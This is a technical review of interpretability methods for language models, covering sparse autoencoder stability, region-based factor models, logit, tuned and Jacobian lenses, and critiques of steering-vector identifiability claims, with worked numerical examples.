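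Adding latents can lower the loss even when the data has no more features to find, so the loss is not a reliable guide to the right dictionary size. Makelov and coauthors considered data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, which only two features generate. For a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

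### Are the disagreements important?

One reply is that the latents that matter most do recur across SAEs. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine, and the rarest in only one. The pattern is weaker between these extremes, where quite a few unshared latents were more active than shared ones.

Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and coauthors (2026) looked at importance more directly and found that latents which recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next word. The unstable latents have weak individual effects and respond mainly to rare surface forms, but as a group they lie in subspaces that do recur. So two runs may find different pairs of axes for the same plane, much as two psychologists could rotate the same two factors differently. In that case, it makes more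 sense to name the subspace than any single latent in it.

Researchers can also try to make training more consistent. Longer training improved consistency in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Braun and coauthors trained SAEs to preserve a model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs varied between seeds, but became stable when they were also trained to preserve the activations in later layers.

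Agreement between training runs is only informative if the runs could have disagreed. Archetypal SAEs, a design known for its stability, start every run from the same point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the stability came from this shared start, and that the advantage disappeared when runs started independently. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that were all trained with the same random seed.

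Consistent answers can also be wrong. In the absorption example, every run could reach the dictionary in which the S latent does not activate on "short", because that dictionary has the lower penalty.

Leask et al. and Paulo and Belrose therefore suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, and choosing its size to suit the task. Someone who wants to know whether a model distinguishes two topics may need only one latent that reliably separates them, even if another SAE would divide the topics differently.

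This seems reasonable for exploration, where SAEs have the advantage that nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. But it gives up on listing every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose recall that researchers originally hoped to do this, partly so that they could check claims like "a model will never lie". Such a check needs a complete list, and an SAE can't supply one if it lacks more than half of the latents found in another run.

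### Regions with local axes

All the methods so far assume that a direction means the same thing everywhere in the space. The circle of weekdays is a problem for this assumption. An SAE can cover a circle with several latents, each active on one arc, but no single latent describes the whole circle, and the number of arcs depends on the dictionary size.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption. They describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as a collection of 1,000 to 32,000 overlapping regions, each with its own centre and its own ten axes. Within region k, an activation is

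x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the centre, z holds ten Gaussian factors, the columns of Wₖ are their loadings, and ε is noise. This is factor analysis, done separately in each region. To describe an activation, one first finds the regions that explain it best and then its position inside them.

Some regions cover a theme, such as film genres, while others cover a single word in different contexts, such as "National" in the names of organisations. Of 670 regions that a language model assessed, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept like emotion may therefore occupy a cluster of regions rather than one direction.

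Shafran and colleagues compared the regions with SAEs on a benchmark that tests whether changing a few components changes one particular variable in the model. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B:

| Variable | SAE | Regions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language of a city | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country of a city | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
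| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

For the three facts about cities, the centres alone did about as well as the centres and local axes together, but for the multiple-choice question, dropping the axes lowered the score from 80 to 39. The local axes therefore contain information that the model uses, at least for that task.

They also judged how much of each description people could understand, which was 96% for regions and 29% for SAEs. This comparison is harder to interpret because a region's description has two large parts, an SAE's has many small ones, and the judges used different criteria for the two kinds.

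The data doesn't fix the local axes, which is an old problem in this subject. The factors in each region are Gaussian, so one can rotate the region's ten axes through 45 independent angles without changing the fit. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the meaningful object is the ten-dimensional subspace.

They nevertheless label individual axes in part of their analysis. In the film region, for instance, they list one axis that promotes words like "fantasy" and "adventure" and another that promotes "sitcom" and "television". Human and machine annotators rarely chose the option "no pattern". Given Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, that is weak evidence for those particular axes. Annotators might find randomly rotated axes from the same regions just as easy to label, so they would need to see those too.

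The regions also depend on modeling choices. Using more regions splits broad themes into narrower ones, especially in Gemma, much as a larger SAE splits the latents of a smaller one. The method also assumes that the noise is independent in each stored coordinate. Rotating the residual stream would break that assumption, so the method could find different regions in a rotated copy of the language model, even though the copy computes the same function.

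## How much does a translation of activations into words depend on the method?

After training an SAE, a researcher still has to name its directions. A lens provides names automatically by turning an activation vector from the middle of a model into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. Different lenses often produce different words from the same activation, so the description can depend on the choice of lens, even though this method looks more objective than having a person spot a pattern in a list of texts.

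### Three lenses

A language model computes its token scores by normalising the final activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U. Every lens applies this same step to an activation h from an intermediate layer, but lenses differ in what they do to h first.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, does nothing to it. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(h)),

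where norm is the model's final normalisation step. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so the assumption is fair near the end of the network. It's riskier further back, because later layers may still have to convert a concept's direction into the one that the unembedding uses.

Nora Belrose and coauthors introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, it fits a matrix A and a constant vector b, then applies the model's last step to Ah + b, where h is the layer's activation. Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens allows coordinates to change between layers, but assumes the right conversion is the one that best predicts the output.

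In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also use one matrix per layer, but they calculate it from the network's own derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix of first-order effects of one vector on another. The J-lens uses

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t,

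where h_t is the activation at position t of the intermediate layer and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

A token scores highly if the activation would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over many contexts. This assumes that the average effect of small changes is a good guide to the meaning of a whole activation.

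Different methods can translate the same vector into different words. Suppose the final layer represents "red" with (1, 0) and "Mars" with (0, 1), and an intermediate activation h is (3, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives "red" a score of 3 and "Mars" a score of 1. If the layers in between swap the two entries on average across contexts, Jh is (1, 3) and the J-lens returns "Mars". If the text is a question about that planet's colour, the model will eventually answer "red", and a tuned lens that can detect this kind of question may already return "red" at the intermediate layer.

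Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose unstated intermediate step was Mars and whose answer was red. They number the layers from 0 to 100. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens gave only fragments like "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then gave "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward.

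### Does the readout depend on the axes?

The J-lens has an advantage over the logit lens here. Suppose someone describes a single layer in new coordinates, so that h becomes Mh for some invertible matrix M, and adjusts the later computation to match. The average Jacobian then becomes JM⁻¹, and

JM⁻¹Mh = Jh,

so every token keeps its score. The logit lens would decode Mh instead of h and could return other words. (If one rotates the entire model, including the unembedding, neither readout changes.)

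This protects only the scores. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with one row of W_U J. These rows, called J-lens vectors, are reading directions. Gurnee and colleagues also use them as writing directions, adding them to activations or describing an activation as a sum of them. Reading and writing directions transform differently under a change of coordinates that stretches the space, so the best sum could contain different words afterwards. Describing an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors therefore depends on the ordinary way of measuring lengths and angles in the residual stream.

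### How much do the lenses disagree?

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the lenses gives meaningful words. The logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors for the same token have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 there, yet the two readouts rarely agree. This disagreement comes almost entirely from the constant b, which doesn't depend on the activation.

Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit-lens vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but the two methods still rarely give the same top token. Fairly similar directions can therefore give quite different words. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the token the model is about to produce.

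The best lens depends on the test. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worst. At matching the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst, scoring below the logit lens through most of the network.

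Gurnee and colleagues see this weakness as an advantage, because a lens that shows the answer early hides the steps that lead to it. That's a good reason to use the J-lens to study intermediate steps, but it doesn't mean that only one lens translates activations correctly.

### Choices inside the J-lens

Each token has one J-lens vector, and the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors are therefore overcomplete, and an activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways. To limit the options, Gurnee and colleagues allow only k vectors at a time and no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, which is a union of k-dimensional cones rather than a subspace, with one cone for each choice of k tokens.

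They describe k, the number of J-lens vectors used, as "somewhat arbitrary" and change it between experiments. They use 10 when removing the strongest J-lens vectors from an activation, 16 when splitting up vectors for concepts, and usually at most 25. The figure of 25 has some empirical support, because a typical activation in the middle layers has about 25 J-lens vectors that improve the reconstruction more than random directions would. But this number varies with the context, and several vectors may together represent one concept. The J-space part of an activation never explains more than 10% of the variance.

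Even with k fixed, one has to search for a good sum. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time and readjusts the amount of each. It is fast but doesn't guarantee the best combination of k vectors.

The translation also depends on the choice of vocabulary. "Blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so when the model read a story involving blackmail, the J-lens returned the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at points where the word would naturally come next, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for correlations between the entries. At the same place in the story, the template lens returned "blackmail".

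The new vectors also worked for interventions. Claude normally says that the composer of *Swan Lake* was Russian, but it said German after the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven were swapped. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't produce this change. However, the template lens sometimes produces the answer early, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words came up so often that Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out.

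They also trained a model to propose whole phrases. When a user's message implied a painkiller overdose, this "oracle lens" returned "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the assistant had replied. So a reader may get a fragment, a word or a phrase, depending on the version of the lens.

How the J-lens is averaged had a small effect on its overall success rate, at least in Sonnet 4.5. With only 10 prompts, the J-lens found more intermediate concepts than the other two lenses, and using 1,000 brought modest gains. Using medians instead of means made little difference, as did holding the model's attention patterns fixed. These tests compared overall success rates, so the words at any particular position could still have changed.

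Including later positions in the average seems to matter more. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, points out that the J-lens only mildly outperforms the logit lens when only effects on the same position are counted. The reviewer attributes this to models often looking up a fact long before they need it. After reading "Michael Jordan", for example, a model retrieves "basketball", although that word is unlikely to come next.

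Many versions of a J-space are possible, so it would help to know when two are equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing J-spaces by how closely each can approximate the activations that actually occur. Two sets of vectors would count as close if their errors are nearly the same, even if they have no vector in common. This test compares the spaces rather than the names of their vectors, but equal errors don't guarantee equal spaces. For example, if all activations lie along (1, 1), the lines through (1, 0) and (0, 1) approximate them equally badly, although the two lines are perpendicular.

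### Two readings of the Assistant direction

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris applied the J-lens in two ways to a single direction, the "Assistant Axis" of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual self, minus the average when it fully plays another role, such as a shaman or a soldier. They calculated it separately in 31 languages.

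The first reading used gradient pursuit to write each axis as a sparse, nonnegative sum of J-lens vectors. The first vector chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. The second reading ranked all tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vector with the axis. Nouns related to assistance ranked highest, and Chinese literary terms dominated the bottom.

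A small example shows why the two lists can differ. Suppose the direction is (3, 1) and the three J-lens vectors, each of length 1, are "help" at (1, 0), "assist" at (0.96, 0.28) and "formal" at (0, 1).

| Token | Dot product with (3, 1) | Amount in the sparse sum |
|---|---|---|
| assist | 3.16 | 3.125 |
| help | 3.00 | 0 |
| formal | 1.00 | 0.125 |

The search picks "assist" first because its dot product is largest. The remainder has almost no component along "help", so the search adds a little "formal" and stops. "Help" is missing from the sum, although it has the second-highest dot product. The same direction is also exactly equal to 3 of "help" plus 1 of "formal". The dot products show which tokens the direction promotes, while the sum gives a few vectors that can rebuild it.

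Disallowing negative amounts also means that a sparse sum describes only one end of an axis. This is presumably why the literary terms appear only in the ranking, which covers both ends.

The difference affects what someone might call the direction. A reader who had only the sparse sums might think of official or administrative prose, while the ranking suggests a contrast between practical and literary language. Yoo and colleagues conclude that most of the axes still encode the assistant. The words are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. An answer in the voice of a shaman or an angel is probably more literary than an ordinary chatbot answer, so the axis may partly reflect style.

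Different axes can also translate into similar words. The cosine similarity between the English axis and those from other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average was 0.743, an angle of about 42 degrees, compared with 0.969 between two separate extractions in English. Yet the first token in the sparse sum was one of the same two for most of these axes.

### Swapping intermediate concepts

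If lens words were only a convention, changing an activation along J-lens vectors wouldn't change the model's answers in the way the words predict. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

They then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant". If V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for these words, the first step is to find the activation's coordinates c on them. The new activation is

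h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two entries of c. With coordinates of 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", this takes away 1.5 of the first vector and adds 1.5 of the second. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps made the predicted new answer the model's top answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded much less often.

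One swap can also change several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures came when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present. Swaps of number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because their J-lens vectors don't match the directions it uses.

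In a harder test, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept, without using the J-lens. They split each probe direction into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped the two parts separately on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
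| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up only about 10–15% of a probe's variance. A similar experiment made all changes the same size, as a test of functional privilege requires. The model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. J-lens vectors brought the substituted item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The J-space part of an independently derived concept vector did so in 59% of trials, and the rest of that vector did so in 5%.

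The reviewer considered another explanation for the swaps. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so that swapping "France" alters the score of "Paris" directly, without changing any intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which is evidence against this explanation. The reviewer accepts the argument in general, but found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the alternative may be right for those.

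The evidence from arithmetic relies less on the lens. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the J-lens readout first, then "42", and then "49" in the final layers. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, confirmed that these quantities affected the answer at the same depths.

The reviewer also reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company, and is convinced that language models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. Yet the reviewer doesn't "see anything canonical" in the J-lens as a way to reach it, and expects that probes or SAEs could reach it too. These two views fit together. If the model uses a direction u, and a J-lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it, then each step along the J-lens vector is also 0.7 of a step along u. The swap can work even though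 the vector is 45 degrees off. Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors overlap with directions the model uses, but not that they are those directions. (The limits of this kind of evidence apply to steering in general.)

### The failed replication on GPT-2

In an informal test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, however, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at that task, so this part of the result doesn't contradict theirs.

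The test also compared how well the lenses predicted tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens averages over future effects, which should help it here. It did worse at every distance. In GPT-2 Small, it typically gave the correct tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

A simple coding error is unlikely to be the cause. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J, and its derivatives matched numerical estimates. Too little data isn't a good explanation either, because increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing.

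But leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the averaging improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did far better. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several positions brought no meaningful improvement. The robustness that Gurnee and colleagues report may therefore not hold for every model.

GPT-2's outlier dimensions are one possible reason. The J-lens has no constant term like the tuned lens's b, so a large component that all activations share also passes through J and can outweigh the differences between tokens. The logit lens also works reasonably well on GPT-2, so it is harder to beat there.

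Model size probably also matters. The two GPT-2 models have 124 and 355 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for the Qwen model in the successful replication. Models as small as GPT-2 may carry out few multi-step inferences before producing a token, so there would be few intermediate concepts for the J-lens to detect. The informal test didn't include searching for such concepts or trying to swap them, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 has anything like a J-space.

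### What the average keeps

Every Jacobian belongs to one text and one pair of positions, and an average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of its average effect is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

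The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the change in the final activation after a small change to the intermediate activation along v. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions. The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the fraction of that remainder left after also averaging over texts.

Suppose a small step along v moves the final activation by one unit in each of two texts. The average of the two movements has length 1 if they have the same direction, 0.71 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. In the last case, the J-lens misses v entirely, even though v matters in both texts. The J-lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and contexts, and a concept whose effect reverses between contexts will be hard to see.

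None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the J-lens may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The small share of variance in the J-space is therefore consistent with the method working, though the theory doesn't predict it. The J-lens and principal component analysis can also pick completely different directions from the same layer, because only principal component analysis chooses directions by how much variance they explain.

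The ordinary J-lens takes a simple average of effects over later positions. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effect at a distance of τ positions by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, which gives a different lens for each frequency ω. At ω = 0, this is the ordinary J-lens. At ω = π, the multiplier alternates between −1 and +1, so an effect that alternates between +1 and −1 from token to token has full strength, although it averages to zero in the ordinary lens.

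One test of the idea used small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose hidden states moved around a ring at different speeds. The ordinary J-lens gave most weight to the state that stood still, and tuning the lens to other frequencies brought out the moving ones. In a language model, high frequencies might bring out grammar, which changes from word to word, while low frequencies might bring out the topic. No frequency has to be treated as the correct one, but a list of words from the ordinary J-lens leaves out most of what changes quickly.

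Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, changed the average in another way: they tried building the J-lens from selected position pairs only, because a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total effect in Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average number of combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

| Position pairs in the average | All six tasks | Multi-step facts | Multilingual |
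|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 48.4 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 31.6 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 33.6 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

The model and the texts are the same in every row, so the differences come from the averaging. Using the strongest 20% seems to improve the results overall, but it makes no real difference for multi-step facts. A higher count isn't always better, because nothing is subtracted when a lens shows a concept where the model isn't using it.

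### Average effects and best fits

Yan and colleagues also show that if activations had a Gaussian distribution, the J-lens's average Jacobian would be exactly the matrix that best predicts later final activations from the current one by least squares. Calculating the matrix from derivatives would then give the same result as fitting it to data.

The average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line can differ when activations aren't Gaussian. For example, suppose later layers convert a quantity h, with mean 0 and variance 1, to 1 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, with a steep but smooth step in between. If h is Gaussian, both slopes are 0.40. But if h is always −1 or 1, equally often, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, while the average slope is 0 because the curve is flat at both values.

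Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. Yan and colleagues accept that this creates an error, and find that the error shrinks towards the last layers. In earlier layers, derivatives and fitted maps can therefore give different words for the same model and data because the activations aren't Gaussian.

The reviewer prefers derivatives for a different reason. When a model's activation represents basketball, a fitted map also picks up whatever later layers usually compute about basketball. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off that further processing, so the result should be closer to what the activation contains at that moment. The template lens supports this argument, since it uses a fitted direction and sometimes returns the answer early. But comparing the J-lens with the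 tuned lens can't isolate this difference, because the tuned lens is meant to predict only the next token, while the J-lens includes effects on many later positions.

Derivatives also have a drawback, because they depend on how the network would respond to values that never occur. In the example where h is always −1 or 1, we could replace the steep step with a straight line through the same two points. The outputs for both values of h would stay the same, but the average slope would rise from 0 to 0.5.

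Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*. We can picture the activations that actually occur as a curved surface that fills only a small part of the space. A Jacobian includes the effects of moving along this surface and of moving off it. Under mild conditions, one can change the effects of moving off the surface, and with them the J-lens readout, without changing the network's output for any activation on the surface. They also showed in a small language model that the readout can change a great deal while the outputs stay almost the same. Probes, SAEs and the logit lens don't have this particular weakness.

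Mackey and colleagues tried a remedy in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, counting only movements along the surface, but this made the lens clearly worse at finding intermediate concepts. From the middle layers on, effects along the surface tended to cancel in the average, and much of the useful information came from movements off the surface.

They think training also shapes the network's behaviour away from the surface, so that behaviour isn't random. This would explain why the J-lens works as well as it does on ordinary models. But the activations and outputs alone don't determine its words. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on every text and still get different J-lens words for the same activation. Both readouts would be correct, because the networks would respond differently to a small change in that activation.

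## Does steering a model show what a direction means?

The words a lens returns can depend on how a network would respond to small changes in its activations. Steering tests such responses directly. If a researcher adds a "politeness" vector to a model's activations and the model becomes more polite, the vector is related to politeness, at least under the tested conditions. Calling it the model's politeness direction requires more evidence, because other vectors might work equally well, and the model might never use this one when nobody is steering it.

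### The null-space argument and its premises

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour isn't enough to identify a unique steering vector v, because v + βv₀ has the same first-order effect for any null-space vector v₀ and any number β. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because none of them contains information about β to first order.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a nonzero v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. J, the matrix of first-order effects on the token scores, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. With Venkatesh and Kurapath's round figures of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 entries, Jv₀ = 0 is 50,000 equations in only 4,000 unknowns. Usually only the zero vector solves them. The model's final normalisation step allows an exception, because a change that only lengthens the final activation has no effect on the scores.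 But the v₀ that produces such a change differs from prompt to prompt, and the argument requires a single v₀ for all prompts.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore.

Venkatesh and Kurapath allow for this by also counting a direction as null if its effect is very small, for example below 1% of the largest effect. That may be good enough in practice, but v and v + βv₀ are then only nearly equivalent, and the difference becomes noticeable when β is large enough.

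They also assume that all prompts depend on the same few dimensions. In their illustration for Qwen2.5-3B, these are 139 of the 2,048 dimensions, and every prompt has the same null space. If each prompt depended on an unrelated set of 139 dimensions instead, 15 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null space. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, but measuring it requires the Jacobians of many prompts.

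The figure of 139, and a figure of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B, came from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, not from J. Once their mean is subtracted, 200 vectors can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would have given a number below 200 for any model. The percentages are also wrong. If 57 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions matter, the null space makes up 98.6% of them, but the paper gives 94.3%, which would be correct for a total of 1,000 dimensions.

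A more basic problem is that the covariance measures how activations vary, while J measures how changes to them affect the output. Steering along a direction in which activations never vary can still have a large effect on the output.

Finally, the proof covers only small steering strengths. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that v and a perturbed version of v gave similar results at every strength they tried, but this is reassuring only if steering with v had an effect.

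### Did the steering vectors change the scores?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They calculated steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and in some tests for humour. Each steering vector v was the mean difference in activations between pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message. They then added a random perpendicular vector v⊥ to each v and compared the results.

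The generated texts were scored from 0 to 1 for formality, politeness and humour, using simple rules based on marker words and sentence length. The average scores with v and with v + v⊥ differed by only 0.05 to 0.16 standard deviations. The random vector v⊥ alone apparently reached 96–102% of the score with v. The abstract of a workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describes this kind of result as 95–100% of the original steering efficacy.

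If a random vector scores almost as high as v, it is more likely that neither vector changed the score much than that both made the model polite, since it would be very strange if almost any direction did that. Suppose a model scores 0.90 without steering, 0.91 with v and 0.90 with a random vector. The random vector has no effect, but its score is still 99% of v's.

The paper's tables don't include scores without steering, but the formality results suggest a ceiling effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe differences of up to 0.022 as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of about 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a formality vector can't raise them much further.

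Steering often has weak or inconsistent effects. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. Two vectors that do very little will pass almost any test of equivalence, so a convincing test has to compare each vector's effect with the behavior of the unsteered model.

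The equivalence also looks weaker in other contexts. When Venkatesh and Kurapath used prompts from settings such as medicine, emails and ethical dilemmas, the differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, and seven of the 24 were above 0.5. They had called differences below 0.2 negligible, so none of these was negligible by their standard.

They also used two methods to extract vectors for the same traits, and the cosine similarities between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. If both versions strongly increased the trait, this would be good evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. If neither did, the similarities would show only that the two methods produce different vectors.

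### What the token scores show

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how much each vector changed the scores of all possible next tokens, which avoids the problems with marker words. If v⊥ lay mostly in the null space, adding it to v should barely change these scores. Adding it changed them 85–105% as much as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath based their conclusion on a ratio instead. They divided the distance between the outputs for v and v + v⊥ by the distance between the outputs for v and a separate random vector r of the same length. All ten ratios were below 1, and they took this as evidence that perpendicular changes have unusually little effect on the output.

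But we should expect a ratio below 1 even if J has no null space. The first distance comes from adding v⊥, which is as long as v. The second comes from replacing v with r, a change of v − r. In a high-dimensional space, v and r are almost perpendicular, so v − r is about √2 times as long as either. If all directions have equally strong effects, the ratio should be 1/√2, or 0.71.

We can also allow v to have a stronger effect than a random direction. If v moves the scores by B, a random vector moves them by P, and the two movements are perpendicular, the expected ratio is

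P/√(B² + P²).

The table uses the measured effect of v⊥ for P.

| Model and trait | Shift from v | Further shift from v⊥ | Expected ratio | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
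| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The expected ratios are close to the reported ones, so the experiment gives no evidence of a large null space. Llama's ratios are lower because v moves the scores more than a random vector of the same length does, which, if anything, suggests that v is special.

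Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of each shift may have no effect on them. Even so, these measurements don't show that v and v + v⊥ are equivalent.

### An argument that doesn't need a null space

A simpler reason why successful steering doesn't identify a direction is that many vectors can have the same effect on the measured behaviour. Researchers usually judge a steering vector v by a score for one behaviour, not by the scores of all tokens. Let g be the gradient of the average behaviour score, which lists how much the score changes for a small change in each entry of v. The first-order effect of v is g · v. Adding to v any vector perpendicular to g doesn't change this effect, and in Llama's 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to g. Even if researchers record the score separately for each of 100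 prompts, at least 3,996 independent directions leave all 100 first-order effects unchanged.

Most of these additions would change something else about the text. For example, one might leave politeness the same but make the model switch to French. So the vectors are equivalent only on the chosen score, and measuring more effects reduces the number of candidates. Venkatesh and Kurapath are still right that success at steering one behaviour doesn't establish that the vector is unique, but their results don't rule out narrowing down the candidates with further tests.

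Experiments on refusal confirm that quite different vectors can steer the same behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared refusal vectors from three extraction methods and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of about 65 to 84 degrees). The study also identified a circuit for each vector, a small set of later connections that is enough to reproduce most of the vector's effect. For any two vectors, the larger circuit contained about 90% or more of the smaller one, and one vector's circuit could largely replace another's. A random circuit of twice the minimum size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

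One possible explanation is that each vector consists of a shared part that later layers use and a leftover part that has little effect on refusal. If the leftovers are perpendicular to each other and the vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.42 means the shared part makes up 42% of each vector's squared length.

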